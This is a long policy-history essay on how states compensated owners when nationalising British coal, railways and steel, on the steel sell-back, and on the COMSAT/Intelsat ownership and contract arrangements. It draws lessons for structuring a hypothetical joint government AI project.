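If investors see an 80% chance of nationalisation, a share worth £100 in private hands and £70 in expected compensation will trade at £76. A government that then pays the market price takes £24 from the owner, and can truthfully say that the market set the figure. Barnes announced the rule after the six days had passed, so speculators could not exploit it. The alternative of 1945 prices was meant to remove the effect of fear of Labour, since Dalton said that few people then expected the party to take over the railways. But Hugh Molson, a Conservative, reminded him that Labour's conference had voted for nationalisation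 in December 1944 and that railway stocks had fallen immediately. The alternative period began two months after that fall. Dalton said he would look into it, but the dates stayed as they were. A government planning a joint AI project would need to choose reference dates that fall before the first serious rumour.

Nigel Birch, another Conservative, accused Dalton of raising the price of the government's own debt. Consols, the undated government stock, had risen from 83 to 95 since Labour announced nationalisation, while the expected takeover held railway share prices down. Invested in 2½ per cent Consols, £100 of compensation would bring in £3.01 a year at the old price but £2.63 at the new one. Dalton defended his policy of low interest rates and admitted that it was largely responsible for the level of compensation.

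The most awkward case for Dalton was a London Transport stock whose interest and principal the government had guaranteed in the 1930s. He argued that the guarantee covered default by the London Passenger Transport Board and lapsed once Parliament abolished the Board. The Stock Exchange Council replied that the public would see this as repudiation, however good the legal argument. Dalton produced calculations showing that the holders would gain on the exchange. He may well have been right, but his argument also showed that a state can escape a guarantee by abolishing the body it covers. An AI company whose compensation depended on the joint project's continued existence would face the same risk.

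Birch summed up the opposition's case by arguing that the government was robbing the shareholders if a tribunal would have awarded more than the market price, and wasting public money if it would have awarded less. Ministers never said what they thought a tribunal would award, though Glenvil Hall, Dalton's deputy at the Treasury, suggested that it might be much less than the market price.

### What the railways were worth

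Dalton's best-known remark in the debate was that the railways were "a very poor bag of physical assets". He said the track was worn, the rolling stock dilapidated and the stations a disgrace, so the Stock Exchange was unlikely to be undervaluing the railways. The companies resented this because the government had controlled the railways since the start of the war and worked them hard. The LNER's chairman blamed ministers for preventing repairs. He said the terms would "bring a blush of shame to the leathery cheek of a Barbary pirate", according to *Background factors*, a page on the railway enthusiasts' site Steamindex.

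The historian Gerald Crompton (1996), in *A very poor bag of physical assets*, rejected the claim of virtual confiscation. He accepted that the war had transformed the railways' finances, but concluded from their economic performance over a longer period that the 1947 terms overestimated both the industry's prospects and its value. A related study, *An awkward fence to cross*, found that between the wars the companies had too much financial capital for their earnings and too little physical investment, and that their existing owners could not solve the problem.

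Hall's official figures support Crompton. Net revenue between the wars ranged from £28.7 million to £45 million a year and averaged about £36 million. The table compares the £908 million price with three possible levels of revenue.

| Yearly net revenue | Years' purchase at £908m | Buyer's yearly return | Price that would return 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £29m (1938) | 31 | 3.2% | £580m |
| £36m (inter-war average) | 25 | 4.0% | £720m |
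| £40m (wartime) | 23 | 4.4% | £800m |

A buyer paying £908 million would have needed £45 million a year to earn 5 per cent, as much as the railways made in their best year between the wars. The price was therefore about twenty times their best interwar profits, while the coal owners received about twelve times their recent profits. Some of the difference is reasonable, because much of the railways' capital consisted of well-secured loans, which investors value more highly than shares in a mine. Ralph Assheton, a Conservative, objected that such multiples meant little when government stock sold for forty times its yearly interest. The price does look less generous at the low interest rates of 1947, but those rates didn't last, and a buyer had no good reason to expect the railways to stay that profitable.

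E. A. Gibbins disagrees in a self-published book, *Britain's railways – the reality* (2003), several pages of which are reproduced on Steamindex. He points out that the companies invested £313.8 million between 1923 and the war, and that the government then wore out their equipment and restricted repairs. Sir Ralph Glyn, an MP and railway director, complained in 1946 that the Treasury had kept, by his estimate, about £100 million of wartime railway earnings after paying the companies a fixed rent. These are good reasons to think the state owed the owners something for the war years, but they don't show that the railways could have earned more in peacetime, so they don't refute Crompton's main point.

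Gibbins's own evidence suggests that the Commission overpaid under another part of the Act. It paid £43 million for about 544,000 privately owned wagons, most of them over forty years old, and had to scrap 55,000 of them in the first year. The price allowed for normal depreciation but not for the wagons' actual condition. Morrison had protested in 1946 that the owners would get a "scrapheap price".

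Owners could resent even a generous price. Ministers compared the compensation with what the railways could be sold for or expected to earn, while stockholders compared their new income with their old income, and the most recent payments had been unusually high because of the war. The sale was also compulsory, so a fair price did not satisfy people who wanted to keep their shares. Jay told the Commons that the terms were better than the prices of most of the previous fifteen or twenty years, and that railway stocks would fall by 15 or 20 points if the government dropped the bill, but this gave holders who had bought for income in the 1920s little reason to be grateful.

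There is little sign that the stockholders' organisations kept up their campaign after the Commission took over. By then they had little to bargain with, since their members owned an ordinary government-guaranteed security that anyone still angry could sell at any time. Later complaints in Parliament came mainly from people who thought the owners had been paid too much.

### The interest bill after 1948

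Like the Coal Board, the Commission owed fixed interest every year, whereas the old companies had been able to cut dividends in bad years. LMS ordinary shareholders, for example, received nothing in 1938. If the railways had earned only £28.7 million, their lowest inter-war figure, the Commission would have had under £1 million left after paying the £27.8 million of interest on the railway stock.

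Dalton had told MPs that the owners' income would fall from £40 million to £22.75 million a year, leaving the Commission £17.25 million a year to spend on better services. But in the same speech he said the railways could not go on earning £40 million, so the surplus depended on profits staying at a level he thought impossible. The extra half a per cent on the stock then cost another £4.6 million a year. Ernest Davies, a Labour backbencher, argued that the Commission should not have to pay more interest than it could easily earn. To Birch, this sounded like an argument for underpaying the owners.

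By the time the burden became a political issue, the Conservatives were back in power under Winston Churchill. In November 1952 he called the compensation a millstone round the railways' neck. He said that if Labour had not nationalised the railways when it did, the shareholders might have had to "go home and nurse their grievances and many of their losses". Five years earlier, his party had called the same terms confiscation. Hansard (1952) also shows that he gave the price as £300 million, and that James Callaghan told him it was between £1,100 million and £1,200 million for the whole transport purchase, with interest of £30 million to £40 million a year.

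Labour members quickly tried to hold Churchill to his words. Jay asked whether the compensation had been too high, and Churchill declined to say (Hansard, 1952). When Emrys Hughes asked him to legislate for a lower rate of interest, he answered "No, Sir" (Hansard, *nationalised industries interest on stock*). His Chancellor, R. A. Butler, also refused to move the yearly charge from the railways to the Treasury (Hansard, *railway stockholders compensation*).

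The prime minister thought the former owners had received too much, and his opponents were urging him to take some of it back, but he refused to cut the interest. This was the best evidence the former owners had that the government's promise was sound. A cut would have meant defaulting on guaranteed debt, some of which probably belonged by then to people who had never owned a railway share.

The Commission went on paying the stockholders until a Conservative government broke it up under the Transport Act 1962. The Treasury then took over £1,443.5 million of the Commission's stock, about two-thirds of it issued for the railways. It also cancelled about £487 million that the Commission owed the government (Commercial Motor, 1963). The new Railways Board still started with a debt of about £1,575 million to the Exchequer. Ministers suspended about £675 million of this, charging no interest or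 repayments on it for the time being, but the Board still had to pay on the remaining £900 million or so.

It is hard to say how much of this debt came from the compensation, because the Commission had also borrowed for new equipment and to cover its losses. A lower price in 1948 would have reduced the interest bill but would not have stopped traffic moving to the roads. The debt also prolonged the dispute over compensation. In November 1967 a Labour MP asked how many more years the payments to past shareholders would continue. The minister replied that there would be no more years of such payments, according to Hansard (1967). The Treasury was paying interest on a government stock, which still had at least ten years to run.

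## British steel, 1949-53: owners paid, and the sale reversed

The state paid steel shareholders in government stock, as it had railway stockholders, and by nearly the same rule. But the Conservatives promised to reverse the purchase, and after winning the October 1951 general election they sold most of the companies back to private investors.

The Iron and Steel Act 1949 covered firms that produced more than 20,000 tons a year of pig iron or steel, or 50,000 tons of iron ore. According to Hansard (1948), George Strauss, the minister of supply, told MPs that the Act would cover 99.3 per cent of the country's steel ingots. Firms producing under 5,000 tons could carry on as before. Firms between these sizes could get a licence on request and double their output or grow to 20,000 tons, whichever was less, but needed the minister's permission to go further. Smaller AI firms would be in a similar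 position under a ban on frontier training.

The state nationalised steel by buying the companies' shares, rather than merging the businesses into new public bodies as it had in coal and rail. A new Iron and Steel Corporation became the sole shareholder, and the companies kept their names, boards and internal organisation. Strauss chose this arrangement, rather than conceding it to the industry, because many of the names were respected abroad and because the companies had spread into other trades, which employed about a third of their 300,000 workers. The industry's leaders had argued that nobody could separate the steelworks from these side businesses, so he took the subsidiaries too. He promised that on the morning after the transfer only the ownership of the securities would have changed, though the Corporation would later replace weak directors.

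### What the shareholders received

Officials based compensation for steel shares on Stock Exchange prices from four days in October 1948, just before the government introduced the bill, or on prices from before the 1945 election if those were higher. Where there was no usable market price, the minister and the stockholders' representative negotiated one, with arbitration if they could not agree. At one Yorkshire company they settled on 60s for each £1 ordinary preference share, according to Dearne Valley History's *Stockholders Meet Report by Mr George Baker*.

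Osbert Peake, who led for the Conservatives on compensation, forecast a total of about £300 million (Hansard). The final amount may have been lower, because the number of companies fell from 107 in the bill to 92 at the transfer, according to Grace's Guide's *Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain*.

Peake also calculated that debenture holders would lose about 20 per cent of their income, preference shareholders 25 per cent and ordinary shareholders nearly half. The stock eventually paid 3½ per cent, judging by its name in a later British government paper. If Peake assumed 3 per cent, the rate on the railway stock, the actual losses would have been nearer 7, 13 and 42 per cent.

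He proposed valuing each company's whole business on the open-market basis that the district boards had used for collieries. If the result was above the Stock Exchange total, the owners would receive the difference, and if it was below, the state would pay less. MPs rejected this by 325 votes to 158. In July 1949 they considered a similar change, which the government again resisted (Hansard, 1949). Glenvil Hall, for the Treasury, said ministers were compensating individual investors and had never claimed that share prices measured the value of a whole company. Like Dalton, he pointed to missed dividends, saying that 84 per cent of the securities had paid nothing in 1934.

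Strauss also denied that fear of nationalisation had depressed the price. He said steel shares had moved in parallel with comparable industrial shares for two years and had recently done better. The comparison was sensible but covered too short a period. Labour had been committed to taking over steel since 1945, so the price could already have included a discount when his two years began.

The owners had a stronger complaint about a broken promise. In May 1946 Strauss's predecessor had asked the companies to keep modernising and assured them, with the Chancellor's authority, that compensation would include a "proper allowance" for approved spending. By Peake's figures, the companies had reinvested £15 million of profit since 1945, more than they paid in ordinary dividends. The coal owners had received cash refunds for such spending, but Hall told the steel owners that the share price already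 reflected it. That was true only so far as investors could see the benefit of unfinished plant, and the companies had kept the share price lower by holding down dividends.

### How the industry and the Conservatives resisted

The Spectator (1949) observed that steel was the only industry whose nationalisation no Conservative politicians or businessmen had ever supported. Strauss admitted that a Gallup poll taken before the bill appeared had found most of the public opposed.

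The steel companies kept producing steel at a record rate, but their leaders withheld cooperation from the government. Since 1946 an Iron and Steel Board, with members from the employers, the unions and the steel users, had supervised the industry for the government. In 1948 the employers' members and some others refused Strauss's invitation to continue, because they objected to his policy. He used the refusal to argue for the bill, saying that the owners held the technical and commercial know-how as well as the works, and could withdraw their help whenever they disliked a government. He was right about the danger, but buying the shares didn't remove it, because the same managers still had the know-how. AI researchers would be in an even stronger position to withhold their help, because they can quit more easily than a steelworks manager.

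The Conservatives concentrated on delaying nationalisation. Strauss had wanted the state to take ownership as early as 1 May 1950. In July 1949 the House of Lords refused to withdraw its last 32 amendments, and the government prepared to override it (*The Steel Rush*, The Spectator, 1949). The Act passed that November, but the transfer did not take place until after the general election of February 1950, which cut Labour's majority from nearly 150 to five.

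The opposition then asked the government to hold off until nine months after the next election (Hansard (1950)). In September Churchill asked for a similar delay (Hansard (1950)) and, when he didn't get it, called the plan "party aggression" by a government that was 1.8 million votes short of a majority (Hansard's *Iron and Steel Nationalisation*). In October Strauss made an order postponing the transfer (Hansard (1950)). On 7 February 1951 Churchill moved that the decision "should be reversed" (Hansard (1951)) and lost. The shares passed to the Corporation on 15 February (Hansard (1951)), eight months before Labour lost office.

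### Selling the companies back

The new government told the Corporation not to change the industry's structure while the government prepared the sale. The Iron and Steel Act 1953 abolished the Corporation and divided its work between a new Iron and Steel Board, which would supervise the whole industry, and an Iron and Steel Holding and Realisation Agency, which would own the companies until it could sell them.

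Duncan Sandys, now minister of supply, set out the terms of sale in 1952 (Hansard's *Iron and Steel Industry Government Policy*). Former owners could pay with their compensation stock, and some wanted the Agency to accept it at face value. Sandys refused, arguing that the Agency would sell the shares at their current value, not their 1951 price, and so should accept the stock at current value too. Former owners therefore had no right to undo the exchange and could only buy shares again at a new price, with stock whose market value might have fallen.

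The Agency made its first sale in October 1953, when it sold United Steel, the largest producer. The Corporation had paid £21¼ million for the company, and the Agency sold it for about £23 million (Hansard), less about £460,000 in costs (Hansard's *United Steel Companies*). The gain after costs was about 6 per cent, less than the rise in general prices since 1951.

Comparisons for the other companies are harder, because the Agency often sold the ordinary shares and kept debentures and preference shares. Hansard (1954) gives the Treasury's total for all sales to June 1954, but the minister warned that it did not compare like with like. Strauss gave the figures for English Steel, and MPs shouted "No" when he did (Hansard (1954)). For Llanelly Steel, a minister gave the price and a Labour MP alleged a loss of £1½ million (Hansard (1960)).

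| Sale | Compensation | What the Agency received |
|---|---|---|
| United Steel, 1953 | £21.25m | about £23m |
| All sales to June 1954 | £108.8m | £68.5m, and securities with a face value of £46.8m |
| English Steel, 1954 (disputed) | £22m | £10m |
| Llanelly Steel, 1960 (disputed) | about £3.25m | £1.75m |

On the Treasury's total, the state recovered the compensation it paid only if the securities it kept were worth at least 86 per cent of their face value. According to figures in the Bank of England's *Sale of the prior charges of seven steel companies* (1961), the Agency sold about £105 million in face value of such securities in 1961 for £85 million, or 81 per cent. At that rate, the sales to June 1954 brought in about £106 million, roughly 2 per cent less than the compensation, not counting the interest the Agency had earned in the meantime.

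Vickers and Cammell Laird, the former owners of English Steel, bought it back. Strauss complained that they had recovered full control and a right to six-sevenths of the profits for less than half the compensation they had received. The gap between price and compensation probably looks so large because the Agency kept part of the company's capital. Even so, former owners gained by being able to regain control without handing back all the money.

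Labour responded by pledging to take back the steel companies sold to private buyers "wherever the public interest requires". About 52,000 people applied for United Steel shares, but the price soon fell below the offer price. According to *Old Money* (Roberts, 2015), analysts blamed institutions that sold because they feared renationalisation. A later offer of shares in Colvilles, a Scottish steelmaker, drew 150,000 applications in a rising market. The shares of the Steel Company of Wales raised £40 million, but the Chancellor admitted that they would not have done so unless the Agency had also put up £40 million of debentures (Hansard, 1961).

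In January 1960, 12 of the Agency's 62 companies were still unsold (Hansard (1960)), and it never sold the largest of these, Richard Thomas and Baldwins. Labour nationalised the main companies again in 1967, issuing government stock to the owners and leaving the new British Steel Corporation with a matching debt of £568 million (Hansard (1973)). The state later sold that corporation too. In July 2026 the government took British Steel back from its Chinese owner, Jingye, and GMK Center (2026) reports that it may limit or refuse compensation.

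### Why payment did not end the dispute

Steel was profitable, which surely made its owners keener to keep it. But the market price already included the profits investors expected, and the state's small gain on reselling United Steel suggests that it had not paid far too little. Fear of renationalisation may have held down the resale price, though. Some coal companies were prosperous too, yet their owners argued over how to divide the compensation instead of fighting the bill.

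The steel managers were also more united than the coal owners. Strauss thought their trade body, the British Iron and Steel Federation, effectively controlled the industry. Their unity made the walkout from the Board possible, but it did not stop the bill. It probably mattered more that the managers were still running intact companies in 1951. The Conservatives could sell those companies one at a time, whereas the National Coal Board had absorbed the pits of hundreds of firms. A government that bought shares in AI laboratories and left the laboratories running would keep their research teams together, but its successor could sell the shares just as easily. A full merger would be harder to undo, but the project would probably lose more of its staff.

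The industry and the Conservatives were already fighting the bill in 1948, when Labour could easily outvote them. Labour's later, tiny majority gave them reason to continue after the Act had passed, because they needed only a delay and one more election.

The Conservative pledge explains more of the reversal than the other factors do, and road haulage is a partial test of this. The Conservatives also sold back much of the nationalised haulage trade, which consisted of small firms and had little in common with steel, but they left coal and the railways in public hands. In both steel and haulage, the party had committed to reversal and could sell the assets in separate lots. Two industries can't settle the question, particularly as a small majority made the pledge more believable.

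Steel shareholders received their compensation stock whether or not they opposed the Act. By the bargaining condition given earlier, resisting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of reversal, multiplied by the gain from it, exceeded the cost of fighting. Compensation gave the state legal ownership of the companies, but it could not secure the managers' cooperation or the acceptance of the owners' political allies while both expected the next government to cancel nationalisation. To get that support, the state would have had to give the owners something to lose from reversal, such as a duty to return the compensation in full if they took their companies back.

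## COMSAT and Intelsat, 1962-73: shares for the telephone companies, contracts for the satellite makers

AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was preparing to enter the satellite business when the United States government stopped it in 1962. Unlike Britain's coal, railway and steel owners, it did not yet have a business for the state to buy, and it received no money. Congress instead created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to run America's part in a worldwide satellite system, and let AT&T and other telephone and telegraph companies buy half its shares. COMSAT then managed Intelsat, the international body that owned the satellites, and ordered them from aerospace firms. This is the closest precedent for a joint AI project, because several governments backed a single system and offered firms shares or contracts instead of cash.

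### AT&T's plan for fifty satellites

AT&T handled almost all the international telephone calls that began in the United States. In 1960 it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, that it wanted to build a satellite system. AT&T estimated that 50 satellites and their ground stations would provide worldwide telephone and television links for $170 million, and that a 30-satellite system would link America, Europe and Hawaii for $82 million, according to Science News' *Science Past from the issue of October 22, 1960*. It wanted the exclusive right to run commercial satellites between the United States, Britain and western Europe, according to Smith (1968), in *An Exploration of the Communications Satellite Corporation*.

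The business looked very profitable. Calculations quoted by EBSCO, a reference publisher, suggested that a satellite system carrying a thousand calls at once would cost about $100 million to build and $20 million a year to run, and might earn $100 million a year. At that rate, it would have repaid its construction cost in 15 months.

The government was surprised and had no policy for dealing with such a proposal, according to NASA, the American space agency. On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy became president, the FCC allowed AT&T to build an experimental link across the Atlantic at its own expense. AT&T built the Telstar satellite, which NASA launched in July 1962 at the company's expense. NASA was paying for two rival designs, a medium-altitude satellite from RCA and a high-altitude one from Hughes Aircraft.

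Lower satellites like Telstar moved across the sky, so a system needed dozens of them, and ground stations needed expensive equipment to follow them. Hughes's satellite would orbit about 22,300 miles up, circling the earth once a day and so staying above the same place. A few such "synchronous" satellites could serve the whole world through simpler stations, but in 1961 the technology for them was less developed.

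Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why Washington didn't want AT&T's system. Kennedy wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space, and he wanted satellites to serve poorer countries, where the two powers were competing for influence. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve them, since most calls ran between America and Europe. The armed forces preferred synchronous satellites because troops could use them through portable stations. The State Department wanted to negotiate with foreign governments itself, a job it had previously left to AT&T. Many officials also disliked the idea of extending the company's monopoly into space.

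AT&T was in a weak position to resist. Only the government had rockets that could launch its satellites, and the FCC had to approve any commercial service. AT&T had no working system that officials would have to seize, so it could expect little compensation if it lost. By the earlier formula, such a firm will settle for little unless it has a fair chance of winning, and AT&T had almost none once the president had decided against it. AI companies would have more to bargain with because they already have working models and paying customers.

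### Who should own the satellites

In 1961 Kennedy's advisers disagreed about who should own the satellite system. The State Department wanted public ownership, which it thought would look better abroad, and the Justice Department agreed because it feared a monopoly. The Defense Department preferred private ownership, mainly because it expected legislation to take too long. They settled on a private company under government influence, which still required legislation.

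Robert Kerr, a Democratic senator from Oklahoma, proposed that only the common carriers, the telephone and telegraph companies that had to serve all customers on regulated terms, should own the company. His plan suited AT&T best, since no other carrier had nearly as much money or traffic. The administration's first bill would also have let other investors own shares.

The carriers were not united. Ted Westfall, an executive of International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), later said that only AT&T had pressed strongly for a monopoly, to protect its existing one in overseas calls. ITT's business was mostly telex and telegrams, and it wanted to be sure of access to whatever satellites and cables the industry used. An ITT scientist testified in favour of synchronous satellites, while AT&T preferred a different orbit. Seavey (1985) recorded these recollections in *Interview with Ted Westfall*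 more than twenty years after the events, and they favour Westfall's own company.

Aerospace firms objected to a system owned by the carriers. Lockheed proposed a company formed jointly by the communications and space-equipment industries under one management, and Hughes wanted a profit-making company open to outside investors. Their concern was reasonable because AT&T owned Western Electric, which made most of its equipment, and a satellite company under AT&T's control could have bought from Western Electric too. That would have left the aerospace firms with neither shares nor orders, even though Hughes had done much of the research on the better kind of satellite.

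Democratic senators Estes Kefauver and Russell Long led the campaign for public ownership. They argued that the State Department already knew how to deal with foreign governments, and that taxpayers had a claim on the result because they had paid for much of the space research. The House passed the compromise bill for a private company in May 1962, but a small group of mostly liberal Democrats filibustered it in the Senate. Smith counts about 200 proposed amendments. On 14 August the Senate voted by 63 to 27 to end the debate, the first time it had cut off a filibuster since 1927. Ending the debate required two-thirds of those voting, or 60 of the 90, so the bill's supporters had three votes to spare. The Senate passed the bill three days later by 66 to 11, and Kennedy signed it on 31 August.

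The most determined resistance came from people who thought AT&T was getting too much. In Britain, Labour members had also complained that the coal owners were getting too much, but only after Parliament had settled the price.

### Half the shares, but not half the votes

The Japanese space agency's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* reproduces the ownership rules of the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. The carriers could together own up to half of COMSAT's voting stock, and each needed the FCC's permission to buy. Other investors could buy the rest, but none could hold more than 10 per cent of the voting stock, so Lockheed or Hughes could become only a minor shareholder. To protect the smaller carriers, the FCC could make one carrier sell shares to another at a fair price.

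The board had fifteen members. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates. This limit mattered because the Act also provided for cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder concentrate its votes on a few candidates. When N seats are up for election, a shareholder is certain of winning k of them if

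its share of the votes > k / (N + 1)

AT&T eventually bought 57.9 per cent of the carriers' half. Winning four of the six seats took 4/7 of the votes, or 57.1 per cent, so without the limit AT&T would have had just enough votes for four. An outside investor with the maximum 10 per cent of the company would have had 20 per cent of the votes in the public half, enough for one seat, which took 14.3 per cent, but not for two.

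Congress also stopped the carriers from charging their customers for COMSAT's voting stock. Regulators usually let a telephone company charge enough to earn a fair return on its rate base, roughly the value of the property it uses to provide service. The Act kept the voting shares out of the rate base, so a carrier that bought them took the same risk as any other investor.

COMSAT sold its shares on 2 June 1964. According to its tenth-anniversary history, it offered 10 million shares at $20 each and received about $196 million after costs. On the first day, investors ordered more shares than were available. A group of 385 underwriting firms sold the public half to more than 130,000 people, who bought fewer than 39 shares each on average, worth about $770. The other half went to 163 carriers. AT&T bought 2,895,750 shares, or 29 per cent of the company, for $57.9 million, about a third of what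 it had expected to spend on its own worldwide system.

ITT was the second-largest carrier shareholder. Westfall remembered its stake as about 21 per cent. That must mean 21 per cent of the carriers' half, because AT&T held 29 per cent of COMSAT out of the carriers' 50 per cent, and 161 other companies had also bought shares. If so, ITT bought about 1.05 million shares for $21 million. ITT had two of the carriers' board seats, Hawaiian Telephone had one and AT&T had three.

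### The carriers keep their customers

The carriers gained more from limits on COMSAT's business than from their board seats. COMSAT was to be a "carrier's carrier", selling satellite circuits to telephone and telegraph companies, which would sell calls and messages to the public. AT&T gave up owning satellites but kept its telephone customers. An excluded AI company could benefit from a similar rule requiring the joint project to supply models to existing firms and not sell to their customers.

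COMSAT kept trying to get round this limit. It wanted to lease 30 circuits directly to the federal government, and the FCC at first seemed willing to allow some direct sales. ITT and other carriers fought the plan, and the FCC ruled that COMSAT should normally supply only carriers. Westfall explained that ITT objected because the carriers couldn't launch satellites, so a COMSAT that sold to the public would have competed with them while controlling satellites they needed. ITT had already faced this problem with AT&T, which charged it $100,000 a year for a cable channel that had cost only $200,000 to build.

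The carriers also agreed to send COMSAT some of their traffic, without which the new company would have had no customers. Westfall said they had split overseas traffic roughly equally between satellites and cables, and he called this a subsidy because satellites cost more. COMSAT's first charge for half of a transatlantic telephone circuit was $4,200 a month. At that rate, four years of payments would have come to about the cost of building the cable channel Westfall described. This rough comparison supports him for 1965, but COMSAT cut the charge twice in the next few years.

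Earth stations caused another dispute. In 1965 the FCC made COMSAT solely responsible for the first three American stations, including one in Maine that AT&T had built for Telstar. In December 1966 it cut COMSAT's share of the American stations to 50 per cent and gave the rest to the other international carriers. The carriers had regained part of the physical system two and a half years after buying their shares.

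### Contracts for the satellite makers

Congress responded to the aerospace firms' complaint by giving them a fair chance at orders rather than a reserved block of shares. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) calls for "maximum competition" in supplying the system and directs the FCC to ensure competitive bidding where appropriate. COMSAT did not make satellites, and Western Electric had no privileged position as a supplier. The table shows the first four orders and when each type of satellite first reached its intended orbit.

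| Contract | Satellites | Maker | First success |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1964 | Early Bird (Intelsat I) | Hughes | April 1965 |
| November 1965 | Intelsat II | Hughes | January 1967 |
| June 1966 | Intelsat III | TRW | December 1968 |
| October 1968 | Intelsat IV | Hughes, with foreign subcontractors | January 1971 |

Hughes, which the carriers' scheme would have left without a stake, won three of the four contracts. AT&T won none, despite having built Telstar. Lockheed also won none, so the promise of competition helped the firm with the best product much more than the others that had complained. Taxpayers had partly financed Hughes's advantage, since NASA had given it the contract for synchronous satellites without competing bids.

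In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Members invested capital and paid for the circuits they used. In return they received a profit on their investment, access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their earth stations. Under the agreements, firms in member countries were also to receive contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

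If Intelsat spent $50 million on satellites and a country had contributed 8 per cent of the capital, that country's firms could expect about $4 million of work, provided they matched the American bids. If their bids were worse or more expensive, they were entitled to nothing. The rule favoured foreign firms only when they could already compete, and in 1964 few could. It protected Intelsat from paying too much but did little to build a European industry. Europe's best long-term gain was probably the technical data, which could help its firms bid later.

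Each member's votes depended on its investment in the system and its use of it. According to Forethought, which offers Intelsat as a model for an AGI project, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Newcomers could take no more than 17 per cent between them, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. (A starting share of 61 per cent would fit this minimum better, since 61 × 0.83 is 50.6.) Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra votes needed for budgets, launches and contracts fell to 8.5 per cent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay a contract but couldn't block it if those three countries sided with the Americans. In practice, the members agreed unanimously on most decisions.

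The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded they lacked the technology. They bargained as a bloc instead, and accepted American control in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate. The promise gave them more influence as the new talks approached. In October 1968, four months before the talks opened in Washington, COMSAT awarded the Intelsat IV contract to Hughes with a provision for extensive foreign subcontracting. The timing was probably deliberate, though European firms were also becoming more capable.

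The final agreements took effect in February 1973. They limited the American vote to 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat over a transition that lasted until 1979. European governments gained more control, but the agreements did not guarantee each country a share of the work, so European companies still had to compete for orders. Intelsat was to choose the bid with the best combination of quality, price and delivery, and when bids were equally good, to award the contract in a way that encouraged worldwide competition.

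### A shareholder with its own cables

The carriers owned half of COMSAT and also owned the undersea cables that competed with it. Rate regulation gave AT&T a reason to favour cables. If the FCC let it earn 8 per cent on its rate base, for example, a $10 million investment in a new cable would add $800,000 a year to its permitted profit. Leasing the same capacity from COMSAT would add nothing, because AT&T could only pass the cost on to its customers. AT&T might therefore prefer the cable even when the satellite was slightly cheaper. The government had recognised this danger early. AT&T was planning a large increase in cable capacity by 1966, and officials pressed it to tell its European partners that it would choose satellites wherever either a cable or a satellite would work.

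Westfall was sure that the carriers' position on the board was a conflict of interest. He told Seavey that he and the other carrier directors left the room whenever the board approached a question that raised the conflict, so as not to inhibit the discussion. This was proper, but it gave them no say in the decisions their companies cared about most. Westfall also argued against COMSAT before the FCC and at the White House while serving as one of its directors.

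The two companies also clashed in Latin America. In Peru, ITT ran the telephone service around Lima and handled all the country's international traffic. According to Westfall, a COMSAT executive encouraged the government to build its own earth station without consulting ITT. Westfall thought this amounted to promoting a state takeover of ITT's business. The government may have preferred to own its international link, as many governments did. Either way, ITT had gained no protection by buying shares in COMSAT.

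ITT bought its stake because it didn't know how satellites would develop, and sold once it concluded that ownership gave it no advantage. Westfall wanted to sell everything at the first opportunity, and thought it easier to argue with COMSAT's managers as an outsider than as a director. ITT's chairman, Harold Geneen, insisted on keeping part of the stake for about another year. According to COMSAT (1969), ITT sold 716,250 shares during 1968, and its two directors resigned in June and December. Westfall said ITT had received about $60 a share. If it got that price for the whole stake, it turned $21 million into $63 million in about four years, without receiving a dividend.

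These sales left the carriers with only about 38 per cent of COMSAT by the end of 1968, but they could still elect half of the twelve shareholder directors. In March 1969 Congress tied the carriers' number of seats to how much stock they held. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-3* (1969) has the official text, and JAXA's *Miscellaneous* reproduces the full scale of seats by stock held.

| Carriers' share of voting stock | Carrier directors | Other elected directors |
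|---|---|---|
| 45% or more | 6 | 6 |
| 40% to under 45% | 5 | 7 |
| 35% to under 40% | 4 | 8 |
| 25% to under 35% | 3 | 9 |
| 15% to under 25% | 2 | 10 |
| 8% to under 15% | 1 | 11 |
| Under 8% | 0 | 12 |

By the end of 1972 about 60 carriers still held roughly 30 per cent of the company, almost all of it AT&T's. AT&T could vote for only three candidates, so under the old rule the other carriers, with about 1 per cent of the stock, would have filled three more seats. Under the new rule the carriers had three seats in total, and AT&T controlled them all.

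The original Act expressly reserved Congress's right to amend or repeal it, so the carriers never had a firm guarantee of their board seats, although their shares were safe. The 1969 change is also weak evidence of a broken promise, because the carriers lost seats only after selling shares.

AT&T kept its shares longer than ITT. Westfall thought AT&T was less free to leave because it was a monopoly at home and wanted the public to see it supporting COMSAT. COMSAT paid no dividend until October 1970, and the 12½ cents a quarter it then paid gave AT&T only about $1.4 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of what AT&T had paid for its shares.

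The conflict became harder to ignore when COMSAT sought to provide satellite services within the United States. It proposed to lease one whole system to AT&T and run another for everyone else, but the FCC rejected this combination in June 1972. The FCC's *Establishment of Domestic Communications-Satellite Facilities by Non-Governmental Entities* (1972) argued that COMSAT was unlikely to compete vigorously with AT&T, which would be one of its main sources of revenue. It also noted that AT&T owned 29 per cent of COMSAT and chose three of its directors, and that every other major carrier had sold its shares.

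In December the FCC let the lease go ahead on stricter terms. AT&T could nominate only directors who had never worked for it or had any other ties to it. If it wanted to sell competitive services by satellite, it would have to give up its COMSAT shares within three years of starting to use domestic satellites. According to COMSAT News (1973), the FCC said the reasons that had led Congress to encourage AT&T's ownership were "no longer controlling". AT&T sold all 2,895,750 of its shares in a public offering in 1973 (COMSAT, 1978), and by 1977 the carriers together held less than 1 per cent of COMSAT.

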